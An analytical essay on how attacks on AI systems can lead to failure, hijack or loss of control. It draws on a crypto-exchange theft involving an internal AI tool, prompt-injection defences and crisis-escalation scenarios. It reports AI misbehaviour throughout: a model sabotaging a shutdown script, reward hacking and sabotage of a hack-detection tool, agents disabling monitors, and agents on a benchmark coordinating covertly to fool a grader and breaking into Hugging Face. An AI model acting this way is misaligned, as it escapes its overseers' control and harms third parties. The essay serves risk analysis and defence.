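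AI companies now publish figures on how often attacks succeed when attackers can try repeatedly. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), a set of strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been above 99% with 100 attempts, so here too some targets were probably much easier than others.

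Newer models resist attacks considerably better in some settings. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser agent worked 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November, with Opus 4.5 and better safeguards, the figure was about 1%, even though the attacker could try 100 times per scenario. The tests were not identical, but the November test was easier for the attacker, so the improvement is probably real. It did not extend to every kind of work, however. When the next model, Opus 4.6, operated a computer without added safeguards, most attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. Buyers therefore need the figure for the job the agent will do and the safeguards it will have.

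### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Most of the operation relied on much older methods, but one of Binance's own AI tools helped them, which makes this the most expensive known attack to involve a victim's AI.

The Binance hack began in June, when an engineer on the team that runs the company's wallets searched online for an AI coding product and downloaded a tampered installer. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. But the attackers had already learned what the engineer's job was and who their colleagues were, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

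In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a project director contacted the engineer on a real recruitment platform, and a supposed HR representative and chief executive then held interviews. Landymore (2026) reports in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* that the attackers also shared a social media account with personal photos and videos to win the engineer's trust. They then set a coding assignment, which the engineer downloaded to a work computer. The assignment contained malware that replaced a real development tool with one that took the attackers' commands, and Binance's security software did not detect the malware.

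On October 20, the attackers used the second engineer's computer and Binance's internal AI tools to reach the devices of two wallet engineers, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). On one of these devices they found a token, or digital pass, that let its holder deploy containers, which are packages of software that run on a company's servers. Binance called the AI tool a "springboard" to this token, The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) reports.

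Nine days later, the attackers deployed a container and ran a malicious script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC they moved 233.46 million units of the currency XRP out of five wallets. They then took about 18,270 bitcoin and large amounts of other currencies. Binance said in its *Security Incident Update*, published within hours, that it had found no sign that anyone had stolen the wallets' private keys. The attackers didn't need the keys, because they could send commands to the service that used them.

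By November 3, Binance and its partners had frozen or blocked about $2.85 billion, and the company promised to cover the losses itself. The FBI announced that North Korea "was responsible for the theft" (quoted in Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*) and linked it to a hacking campaign called TraderTraitor. Kim Yo-jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, called the accusation a "grave political provocation".

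The AI tool contributed one step, the move from one employee's computer to two more valuable ones. It did not choose the victims, write the malware or sign the transfers. The attackers may have planted instructions for the tool to read, or they may have used it through the engineer's account, as the engineer could have done. In the second case the tool worked correctly, but for an unauthorized user, and the theft was not an induced failure. The theft is therefore not a proven case of prompt injection.

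 It is much better evidence that an internal AI tool can extend what a thief can reach from one stolen laptop.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI was the only new element. The rest was a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," Segal said. This fits Binance's account and corrects the claim in Landymore's title that vibe coding (letting AI write one's software) was to blame. The engineer in June was looking for an AI coding product, but the harm came from a fake download, not from AI-written code.

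Segal also called the theft the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. Smaller attackers had already tried using victims' AI tools. In August 2025, thieves slipped malware into Nx, a popular package for building software, and the malware instructed AI coding assistants on victims' computers to search for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The Binance thieves might have succeeded without the AI tool, because they controlled an employee's computer and had nine days to find another route. Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and plans to invite outside experts to review the incident. Their review may show how much the tool mattered.

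### What the defences cost

Limiting an agent's permissions is the most dependable defence, because it works even when the model is completely fooled. For example, an attacker can't leak a mailbox by email through an agent that has no ability to send email. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) turns this into a rule of thumb. Without human supervision, an agent should have at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or data, and the power to change things or communicate with the outside. The rule would forbid many of the jobs people most want agents to do unsupervised. An email assistant, for instance, needs all three, because it has to read messages from strangers, see private correspondence and send replies.

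Another approach separates trusted from untrusted text. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, built a system called CaMeL with two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads the untrusted material and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or an address, but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any action that breaks a fixed policy, such as sending a private file to an address taken from a stranger's email.

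CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That loss is small for office work, but it grows when the agent can't plan in advance, for instance when it has to read an error message before it can decide what to do next. Somebody also has to write the policies. The guarantees cover the agent's actions but not the accuracy of its reports, so an attacker could still corrupt a summary of enemy positions and lead the officer who reads it to take the harmful action.

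The remaining option is to have a person confirm consequential acts. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and each approval takes ten seconds, its user spends over half an hour a day approving them and will probably stop reading the requests. Anthropic found that confining its coding agent to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, cut permission requests by 84% in internal use, so people can pay more attention to those that remain. But people can only judge what a request shows them, and a hijacked agent may describe a harmful act in harmless terms. Requests should therefore come from ordinary software that displays the actual recipient, file or command.

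None of these measures would have stopped Binance's engineer from opening the coding assignment. Segal recommends running unfamiliar code on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterward. Segal also wants companies to promise that employees who report such a mistake won't be punished for job hunting. Tighter permissions could have helped later, by keeping an AI tool on one engineer's computer from providing access to two others.

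### Who controls a hijacked agent

The owner of a hijacked agent can no longer direct it reliably, so the hijack can meet the definition of loss of control while it lasts. But the agent usually serves the attacker, who has gained much of the control the owner lost. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 were different because no outsider was steering them.

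A hijacked agent is in some ways more predictable because an attacker is directing it. A thief who wants money or a spy who wants secrets gains nothing from an agent that behaves erratically and attracts attention. The owner also has a good chance of regaining control. The agent's weights are unchanged, so the owner can end the session, revoke its permissions, delete the planted text and start again, though the attacker will still have any password stolen through the agent.

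An attacker's control over a hijacked agent depends on how the two are connected. An attacker who operates an agent through a stolen account can watch what it does and correct it, but one who hides text in a web page may get only one message, without knowing which agent will read it, what tools it will have or how it will interpret the words. If the agent misunderstands, the attacker can't stop it. A worm that copies itself between agents is even harder to stop, and it could keep spreading after its creator had abandoned it or been arrested.

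## From induced error to loss of control

An AI system that obeys instructions in a planted email or misreads a painted bus has failed, but its owners may still control it. A simple test is who could stop the system once somebody notices the problem. If the people responsible for it can, the attack has caused a stoppable failure, however much harm came first. If only the attacker can, the attack is a hijack. If nobody can, the system is a runaway.

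Hijacks and runaways both count as loss of control, and a case can move from one category to another. If a hijacker's connection drops, the hijacked system may become a runaway. A runaway becomes a stoppable failure if someone finds the computers it runs on and cuts their power. Even owners who have an off switch won't use it if they never suspect that their model is poisoned.

Most attacks cause only errors because they depend on something the attacker has to keep supplying. If you remove the paint from the bus or delete the email, the system behaves normally again. An attack causes loss of control only if the misbehaviour continues without the attacker's help and despite the owners' attempts to stop it. No publicly known attack on an AI system clearly meets both conditions.

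### How three frameworks treat attackers

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a definition for policymakers that divides loss of control into three degrees. The researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, only 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. A "deviation" does less than about $1.4 billion of damage, a threshold adapted from an American government risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control is worse, but people can still contain it, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

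Financial loss is a crude measure of loss of control. The October 2026 theft from Binance cost about $6.3 billion, more than four times the threshold, yet the thieves seem to have been in control throughout.

Stix and colleagues argue that control is lost only when a malfunction occurs in a system that already has enough capability and access to do great harm. The malfunction may be misalignment, or a "pure malfunction" such as an older GPT model explaining the word "distribute" when users asked about an unrelated rare string. In a footnote, they grant that hostile inputs from insiders or state-affiliated actors could cause either kind, but they don't cover the details. They also found that American defence documents sometimes use "loss of control" to mean an adversary hijacking an autonomous or nuclear weapon. A general and an AI researcher who both call loss of control a serious risk could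 therefore mean different events.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, defines loss of control as a state in which an AI system diverges so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. The report applies to AI systems a method that American intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to spot signs of an enemy attack. Its seven warning signs are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one only in training, and gradual drift. Its six warning levels run from normal operation to an emergency in which controls have failed and harm is spreading at scale. Past a certain point, people can restore a safe state only by destructive measures.

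All seven signs describe the AI's own behaviour, whoever caused it. A hijacked agent that gave itself new permissions would count as acquiring resources without authorisation, and the warning level would rise. This is useful as an alarm, but the people who respond also need to look for an intruder, because retraining the model won't help if someone outside is still sending it instructions.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the narrowest definition, which follows the 2026 International AI Safety Report. AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. This excludes hijacks, because the attacker controls the system. In what the paper calls "adversarial" loss of control, the adversary is the AI itself, and the response is a series of escalating measures that could go as far as shutting down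 power grids. "Accidental" loss of control, for instance when many AI systems interact too fast for people to intervene, calls for circuit breakers, which are automatic stops that reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange.

An outside attacker fits neither category well. Suppose an attacker provokes a group of trading agents into a destructive spiral. A circuit breaker would stop the spiral, but the attacker could restart it after the reset, or trip the breaker repeatedly to keep the market closed. None of the three frameworks treats an outside attack as a separate cause that needs its own response.

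### When an attack exposes hidden misalignment

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount an experiment in which a program had to collect a coin in a simple video game. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When researchers later put it in the middle, the program ran past it to the right end, because it had learned to go right rather than to collect coins. Nobody attacked the program, but an opponent who understood what it had learned could have made it fail just by moving the coin.

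A similar gap in a powerful system could lead to loss of control if the system had a hidden aim that conflicted with its operators' wishes, testing had missed it, and the attacker's input led the system to act on it. There is some evidence for each of these conditions. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models sometimes recognise when someone is testing their alignment and behave covertly less often when they do, so clean test results may make models look safer than they are. In a controlled experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs to continue its task. Clearer instructions made sabotage rarer, but some models still did it.

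The argument is weakest on what happens after the induced error. These experiments show models resisting or hiding something during one task, and operators can end a task. To escape control, a model would have to keep pursuing its aim after the triggering input was gone and have enough access to avoid a restart. An attacker also has little reason to rely on an aim that nobody has identified, since the results could harm the attacker too. Loss of control seems more plausible as a side effect of an attack with some other purpose.

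### When a narrow fault spreads

Someone who tampers with training may cause more misbehaviour than they intended. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant inserted security holes without telling the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or the future of AI. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers to open questions on unrelated subjects, for example that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, where the original GPT-4o never did, and about 6% of the time on a broader set.

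The broad misalignment largely disappeared when the researchers trained the model on the same insecure code but had the user request it for a security course. The model seems to have learned something from the apparent intention behind the examples. The researchers also trained a version to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. This version gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the trigger was present, but did so less than 0.1% of the time without it.

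Others have since found the effect in different models and with different data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and training methods. But it reports that the measured rate depends substantially on the judge and threshold, and that common measurements don't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The 20% and 40.7% therefore can't be compared directly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that the misbehaviour is also uneven across questions.

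The cause is still in dispute. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers evidence that the bad behaviour draws on something the model already contains. The researchers identified a small set of directions in the model's internal activations that four unrelated kinds of bad training data had in common. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no bad training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects also increased broad misalignment. This is bad for defenders, because an attacker who spreads bad data widely may also be harder to catch.

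MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in November 2025 that a model can become broadly misaligned without anyone training it on malicious examples. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing the task, for instance by making a test program report success. They gave a model documents describing such cheats, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where it could cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it also scored higher on measures of other kinds of misalignment. In one test, it tried 12% of the time to sabotage the code of a tool for detecting reward hacking. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned deceptively in about half of its responses.

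Ordinary safety training then made the model behave well in chats but left it misaligned in some agentic tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It reduced the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model kept cheating. So developers have a simple remedy, as long as they know which tasks allow cheating. An opponent could exploit the tasks they don't know about by supplying flawed training tasks or publishing descriptions of cheats, though no one has shown an outsider doing this.

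The step from bad answers to loss of control is the least certain part. A model that recommends enslaving humanity when asked for its opinion has not tried to escape control, and its developers would probably withdraw it. In the experiments, the researchers also had far more influence over the training than most outsiders would have. A spy who wants a hidden flaw in a coding model has reason to avoid causing broader misbehaviour, because it could reveal the tampering. But the spy can't be sure of avoiding it, and if it appears only with a trigger, or only in agentic work, it might go unnoticed until the model is in use.

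### When an attack removes the means of stopping a system

An opponent can also attack the equipment that people use to supervise an AI, rather than the AI itself. Jamming may cut a drone's radio link, and an intruder may switch off a monitor or lock operators out of their accounts. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that real monitoring systems had caught many harmful actions by AI agents, but that agents could disable or fool these systems.

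Losing the controls is dangerous mainly when the system is already misbehaving, or starts to before the controls return. If each problem arises by chance in one hour out of 1,000, and the two are independent, they coincide in about one hour in a million. An attacker who can disable the controls and waits for the system to misbehave, or who causes both problems, makes the coincidence far more likely.

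The outcome then depends mostly on what the designers chose as the default. If a drone lands when it loses its link, jamming causes a stoppable failure and the owner temporarily loses the use of the drone. If it continues its mission, nobody can call it back until the link returns. An agent in a data centre can likewise be designed to stop unless a person or a trusted program renews its permission every ten minutes.

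This default is where an attack is most likely to fail, and in peacetime a careful operator can keep it that way without giving up much. In war the operator gives up more, because the enemy can stop the system at will by cutting off contact. An army whose drones keep landing when jammed will want drones that carry on alone. Attacks on communications can thus lead the army to give up some control in advance, without any further attack.

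### When stolen weights run without safeguards

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring or usage limits, and the developer can't turn that copy off. The copy keeps any safety training stored in the weights, but that training may not last. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that earlier research found cheap fine-tuning on small amounts of data can make a model much less likely to refuse harmful requests.

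At first, such a theft is only a hijack of one copy. The developer still controls the original, and the thief controls the stolen copy and wants to keep it under control. The theft becomes a runaway only if the thief also loses control. This could happen if the model has dangerous tendencies that the developer knew how to contain but the thief does not, or if the thief is in a hurry.

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that wartime time pressure and scarce resources can push governments and armed groups to deploy less safe AI systems. They add that a state whose institutions are breaking down may let AI take over intelligence work and decisions from people, and that the confusion of war makes failures harder to spot. They call this the most speculative part of their analysis, and it depends on such groups obtaining highly capable models, by theft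 or otherwise.

The need for computing power limits the danger, because a very capable model cannot do much without specialised hardware. Gruetzemacher lists data centres first among the infrastructure that a runaway AI would need to survive, and a data centre's owner can cut the power. But if the model is running in a rival state, the people who understand it best may not know where it is, and they could not shut it down without that state's cooperation or an attack on its territory. The rival might also refuse to admit that it has a problem.

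### When the attacker's own tool spreads

An attacker can lose control of a weapon as well. The clearest precedent, which did not involve AI, is the malware now called NotPetya. Hackers from Russian military intelligence released it on June 27, 2017, through the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. It combined a leaked American hacking tool with a program that collected passwords from computers' memory, and it spread through company networks without further instructions.

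NotPetya's target was Ukraine, but any company with an office there that used the program could let the malware into its global network. According to Andy Greenberg's account in *Wired* (2018), the Danish shipping company Maersk had to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. The malware also hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft. A White House estimate put the total damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya's creators disguised it as ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. The creators also had no way to recall the malware.

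NotPetya was a runaway while it was spreading. It briefly met the two conditions because it needed no further help from its creators and moved faster than defenders could react. But it used a fixed set of methods and could not adapt, so the outbreak ended once companies had disconnected their networks and repaired their computers. An AI tool that looked for new weaknesses whenever defenders fixed an old one might last much longer.

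Such a tool would need a computer that can run its model, however. NotPetya was a small file that ran on ordinary office computers, but a model with 100 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes. Copying it over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes more than two hours, and most computers that received it could not run it at a useful speed. The tool could instead send prompts to a model in a commercial data centre, but the company that runs the model could block its access. It could also use AI systems that its victims already have, as in Cohen, Bitton and Nassi's test of an email worm. That avoids copying a model but limits the tool to victims with suitable agents.

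These constraints will probably weaken as small models improve and more companies install powerful ones. For now, they make a self-spreading AI weapon easier to stop than its capabilities alone suggest. A sensible attacker would also build in limits, such as an expiry date. NotPetya's creators either didn't think of this or didn't care enough to do it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had no known outside attacker, which makes it useful for judging what such an attacker could add. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat.

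OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal store. One agent discovered it could leave messages there by creating folders with long names. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

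The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags. But they believed that a grader would read the record of their actions and reject any flag they had not earned. OpenAI had never set up such a check, but hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool it. Some hoped to find clues on Hugging Face. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents used malicious datasets to read files on the company's servers and then to run their own code there. About 700 agents took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back for ethical reasons.

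Nobody at OpenAI had asked for any of this, so for several days the company was not reliably directing its agents. But people could still stop them. A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. OpenAI later deactivated the main model involved. The failure was serious, but it falls well short of Gruetzemacher's definition.

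It also shows how hard it can be to end a problem after noticing it. The agents' heavy use of the software store had already caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI paused some evaluations and moved to a fresh copy of the store on July 6, which erased the existing messages. It allowed experiments to restart on July 7, and by the next evening agents had set up new message boards. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI system from neutralising the threat it poses, and warns that lifting containment too early brings the old conditions back. Something like this seems to have happened here on a small scale.

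An outsider could have led the agents to attack another target. The agents were looking for anything that might reveal how the grader worked, and they searched the open internet for credentials. A hostile state could have published working credentials for a rival's network, with a hint that the network contained the answers. The state would not have needed access to OpenAI's systems, and the resulting attack would have appeared to come from OpenAI.

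Someone who got inside could have given orders, because the message board had no reliable way to check who had written a message. One agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another and triggering an unwanted action. A single coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. An intruder posing as that coordinator might have redirected a good part of the group. Agents sometimes agreed to experiments that put their own tasks at risk because others told them it would help everyone.

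An intruder would still have struggled to keep control. Agents ignored some orders to stop and overwrote each other's work. On July 13, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically because of the impersonation, although at least one acted on a signature without checking it. An outsider could probably have started or worsened the attack more easily than they could have stopped it. Attacks on large groups of agents are worrying mainly because an attacker can gain influence over a group easily and still be far from able to control it.

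METR's account is limited because its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read the records, and did not examine the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The main events are well documented, but what an outsider might have achieved can only be inferred.

### How an attacker changes the odds

Whichever way control is lost, three things have to happen. The system must have an exploitable flaw, something must trigger it, and the people responsible must fail to contain the result:

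P(loss of control) = P(exploitable flaw) × P(triggered, given flaw) × P(not contained, given trigger)

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang use similar products of probabilities for terrorism and for war between great powers, but they decline to do so for loss of control because the numbers would give false precision. They are right that nobody can estimate these probabilities well, but invented numbers can still show how the terms interact. The table uses such numbers to compare an operator who has prepared for attacks with one who has not, over one year.

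| Invented probabilities | Unprepared, no attack | Unprepared, attacked | Prepared, no attack | Prepared, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable flaw | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Triggered, given flaw | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Not contained, given trigger | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Loss of control | 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) | 0.02 (1 in 50) | 0.000015 (1 in 67,000) | 0.0012 (1 in 830) |

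For the unprepared operator, the attacker makes a trigger 20 times as likely and failed containment ten times as likely, so the overall risk is 200 times as high even though the system is no more flawed. A trigger is more likely because the attacker searches for one, as the adversarial program did in Go. Containment is less likely because the attacker can choose a bad moment for the operator, disable the monitor, or set off many copies together. An attacker who poisons the training data also makes a flaw more likely.

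These figures include hijacks. If the attacker stays in control in nine out of ten uncontained cases, the unprepared operator's chance of a runaway is 1 in 500. That is still 20 times the operator's total risk of losing control in a year without an attack.

The threat of attack can also reduce the risk. An operator who expects attacks has reason to test harder, limit what agents can reach and rehearse shutdowns, all of which also help against accidents. In the table, a prepared operator with less than about a 7% chance of being attacked in a given year is safer than an unprepared one with no chance of being attacked. A small attack can also expose a flaw while the system is still too weak to do much damage, as the attacks on KataGo did.

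How far this goes in practice depends on how the operator responds to the threat of attack. A company that can delay a release may test more, but an army that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may deploy sooner, with fewer checks and more autonomy for the system. Attackers also have reason to save their best discoveries until they matter, so flaws that come to light early are more likely to have been found by careless or less capable attackers.

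## How an induced failure can escalate a crisis between states

A failure that the system's owners fix within an hour can still start a war if a rival has already responded to it. An army can switch off an air-defence system that has mistakenly shot down a neighbour's plane, but the neighbour may already be preparing to retaliate. How far such an incident goes depends partly on strategic stability, a condition in which rival states have little incentive to strike first or escalate in a crisis.

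In *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, CSET describes three paths from a failure of AI to escalation:

- Accidental escalation: a state interferes with a rival's AI, or uses AI in an attack, and the operation has effects that nobody foresaw.
- Inadvertent escalation: an insecure, badly trained or misapplied system gives leaders false information, and they take a step they would otherwise have avoided.
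- Deliberate escalation: leaders discover that somebody has compromised one of their AI systems, doubt that their forces will work or survive, and act early because they expect a war.

A dilemma underlies all three. Leaders adopt AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield and the enemy, but relying on it adds uncertainty about when the AI will fail.

### A fictional crisis

Suppose Arvia and Bresk, two nuclear-armed states, claim the same strait. Bresk starts a naval exercise there, and Arvia wants to slip a convoy past it to supply an island garrison. Arvian hackers break into the company that makes Bresk's image-recognition model and alter the model so that Bresk's drones overlook the convoy, which gets through.

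The hackers did not know that the company also installs this model in Bresk's air-defence batteries, where the change affects how it labels aircraft. That evening, the model in one battery labels an Arvian patrol plane as an incoming missile. The crew has seconds to decide, trusts the label and fires, killing the 11 people on board. This is accidental escalation, since neither government wanted a plane shot down.

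Arvia's decision-support system combines the loss of the plane with intercepted radio traffic. Much of the traffic is fake, sent by Bresk to make its forces seem larger and deter an attack. The system counts the invented units as real and reports an 80% chance that Bresk will invade the island within two days. Arvia's leaders order their mobile nuclear missiles out of their bases, where the missiles would be easy targets. They regard this as a precaution, but Bresk's satellites show missiles moving into firing positions. This is inadvertent escalation, because the leaders chose to move the missiles but did not mean to threaten a nuclear strike. With accurate information, they would probably have waited.

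Bresk orders urgent checks of its own systems. Technicians discover that an intruder entered its missile force's network eight months ago and had access to the AI model that plans launches. They cannot tell whether the intruder copied or changed the model, and need two weeks to find out. A general warns that Bresk's missiles may be useless if Arvia strikes first, and recommends attacking Arvia's command posts tonight. If the leaders agree, they will be escalating the crisis deliberately.

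Their choice depends on three numbers. Let p be the probability that Arvia attacks soon, F the cost to Bresk of striking first, and W the cost of waiting and then being hit. If waiting costs nothing when no attack comes, striking first looks better when

p · W > F, or p > F/W

Suppose F is 60 and W is 100. Bresk should then strike only if it thinks an attack is more than 60% likely. If the compromise means that Bresk might be unable to retaliate, W could rise to 150, which would lower the threshold to 40%. The moving missiles and the old intrusion also make an attack seem more likely, so p might rise from 20% to 45%. Because that is above the new threshold, Bresk would now have a reason to strike, though it would have waited that morning.

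In a real crisis, people have more chances to stop. The battery's crew might hesitate, or an Arvian analyst might ask for a second source. Somebody did ask for one in 2026, before American forces boarded the Chinese ship that a chatbot had wrongly linked to a nuclear weapons programme. If each of the three steps had an independent 20% chance, the chance of all three happening would be less than 1%. But the steps are not independent, because each makes both sides more nervous about the next.

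### Why states break in early

Hoffman argued in 2021 that machine learning gives both attackers and defenders a reason to enter each other's networks long before a conflict. This could explain why Arvia would have been in Bresk's missile network eight months before the crisis.

An attacker without inside knowledge of a model has to practise on a substitute, or probe the real one and risk alerting its owner. Stealing the model or its training data, or planting a flaw during development, is more reliable. A state that waits for a crisis before doing any of this may be too late.

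Defenders cannot train a model to resist every attack, but if they know which attack a particular enemy is preparing, they can train against it or block it by ordinary means. The surest way to find out is to look inside the enemy's network, or a third country's network that the enemy is using.

The victim may be unable to tell whether an intruder is spying on a model or preparing to attack it. A spy who only wants to study the model may still learn enough to defeat it, so the victim has reason to fear an attack. The victim may break into the intruder's network to find out more, which gives the intruder the same fear. If the victim discovers an old intrusion during a crisis, the intrusion can look like the start of an attack.

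Prepared attacks also stop working when the owner retrains the model. Hoffman warns that this creates a "use it or lose it" problem, in which a state that has spent months preparing an attack is tempted to use it at the first sign of war. The defender may feel similar pressure after finding a serious flaw that it cannot quickly repair.

Hoffman presents all this as a possible worst case, which assumes that automated cyber defence will become good enough for leading states to depend on and that its known weaknesses will last. Better security for machine learning would only partly help. Defenders would have less need to spy on attackers, but attackers who could no longer find flaws in finished models would have more reason to sabotage models during development. Slow preparation of attacks can be stabilising, because a state without one ready cannot retaliate on impulse.

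The argument applies best to secret, custom-built systems. If an army uses a model with downloadable weights, its rivals can study a copy without breaking into anything. That removes one reason to intrude but also makes an attack easier to prepare.

### Why secret weapons deter poorly

Arvia might have ended the crisis on the first evening by admitting that it had altered the model. But it would then have lost its access to Bresk's supplier, and the officials handling the crisis may not have known about the operation. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) explains how this kind of secrecy can make war more likely.

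Nuclear weapons deter partly because states can show them off. An enemy who knows how many missiles a country has still cannot be sure of stopping all of them, and one may be enough to destroy a capital. The Soviet Union therefore paraded its missiles through Red Square. Cyber attacks, by contrast, depend on the victim not knowing about them in advance. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it exploited within weeks of its discovery. An attacker who describes a cyber weapon in enough detail to make the threat believable has usually told the victim how to defeat it.

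States are more likely to go to war when they disagree about who would win. Suppose two states each think they have a 50% chance of winning a disputed territory, and each expects war losses worth 20% of the territory's value. Each should prefer any deal that gives it more than 30% of that value to fighting, so many deals would suit both. Now suppose one state secretly disables the other's command network. The attacker now expects a 90% chance of winning and losses worth 10%, so it demands at least 80%. Its rival doesn't know about the operation, so it still demands at least 30%. The demands add up to 110%, so no deal can satisfy both.

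Lawfare's *Digital Strangelove* points out that a state may prepare such an operation only in case deterrence fails, but that preparing it can make deterrence more likely to fail.

Gartzke and Lindsay describe what they expect in a nuclear crisis, depending on whether a state's nuclear command system has been attacked and whether the state detects an attack.

| What the target detects | No real compromise | Real compromise |
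|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War becomes more likely |
| A compromise it cannot fix | The rival can bluff, or the target may strike early | The rival can demand concessions, or the target may strike early |
| A compromise that it fixes, or thinks it has fixed | Hostility spirals | Hostility spirals |

Gartzke and Lindsay consider undetected attacks especially dangerous, because the target keeps making threats that it can no longer carry out. The riskiest pairing is a strong cyber power and a weaker nuclear state, such as the United States and North Korea. The stronger state has the skill to disable the weaker one's arsenal, and the weaker one may go to the brink of war believing that its arsenal works. Even so, they say these operations slightly raise a risk that is still minuscule.

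Their analysis concerns computer networks in general, and AI may change one part of it. Revealing an attack usually disarms it because the victim can patch the flaw, but a flaw in a neural network can't simply be patched. An attacker could therefore reveal a flaw in a rival's targeting model and still be able to exploit it for days or weeks. That would make the flaw more useful as a threat than most cyber weapons, unless the victim can manage with the model switched off.

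The argument also depends on how openly states display their nuclear forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Without such agreements, rivals may find it harder to agree on the balance of power, even before any hacking takes place.

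### Malfunction, misalignment or attack

In the fictional crisis, Bresk could truthfully say that its air-defence battery had malfunctioned. Arvia's leaders would have little reason to believe this, because a government that had shot down the plane on purpose would say the same thing.

As with the burnt buses, the logs may fit an accident, misalignment or tampering equally well, so people judge the cause by what seems likely in the circumstances. Suppose that in a quiet month an air-defence system has a 2% chance of a serious accident, a 0.5% chance of a failure through misalignment, and a 0.1% chance of an attacker causing a failure. If it fails, the chance that an attacker was responsible is 0.1/2.6, or about 4%. In a crisis, the chance of an attacker causing a failure might rise to 2.5%. If the other two chances did not change, an attacker would then be responsible for half of the failures,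 even though the logs look the same.

However, a crisis also exposes systems to untested conditions. If this doubles the chances of an accident and of misalignment, an attacker would cause only a third of the failures. Leaders who consider only the greater risk of attack will blame their rival too often, including for faults in their own systems.

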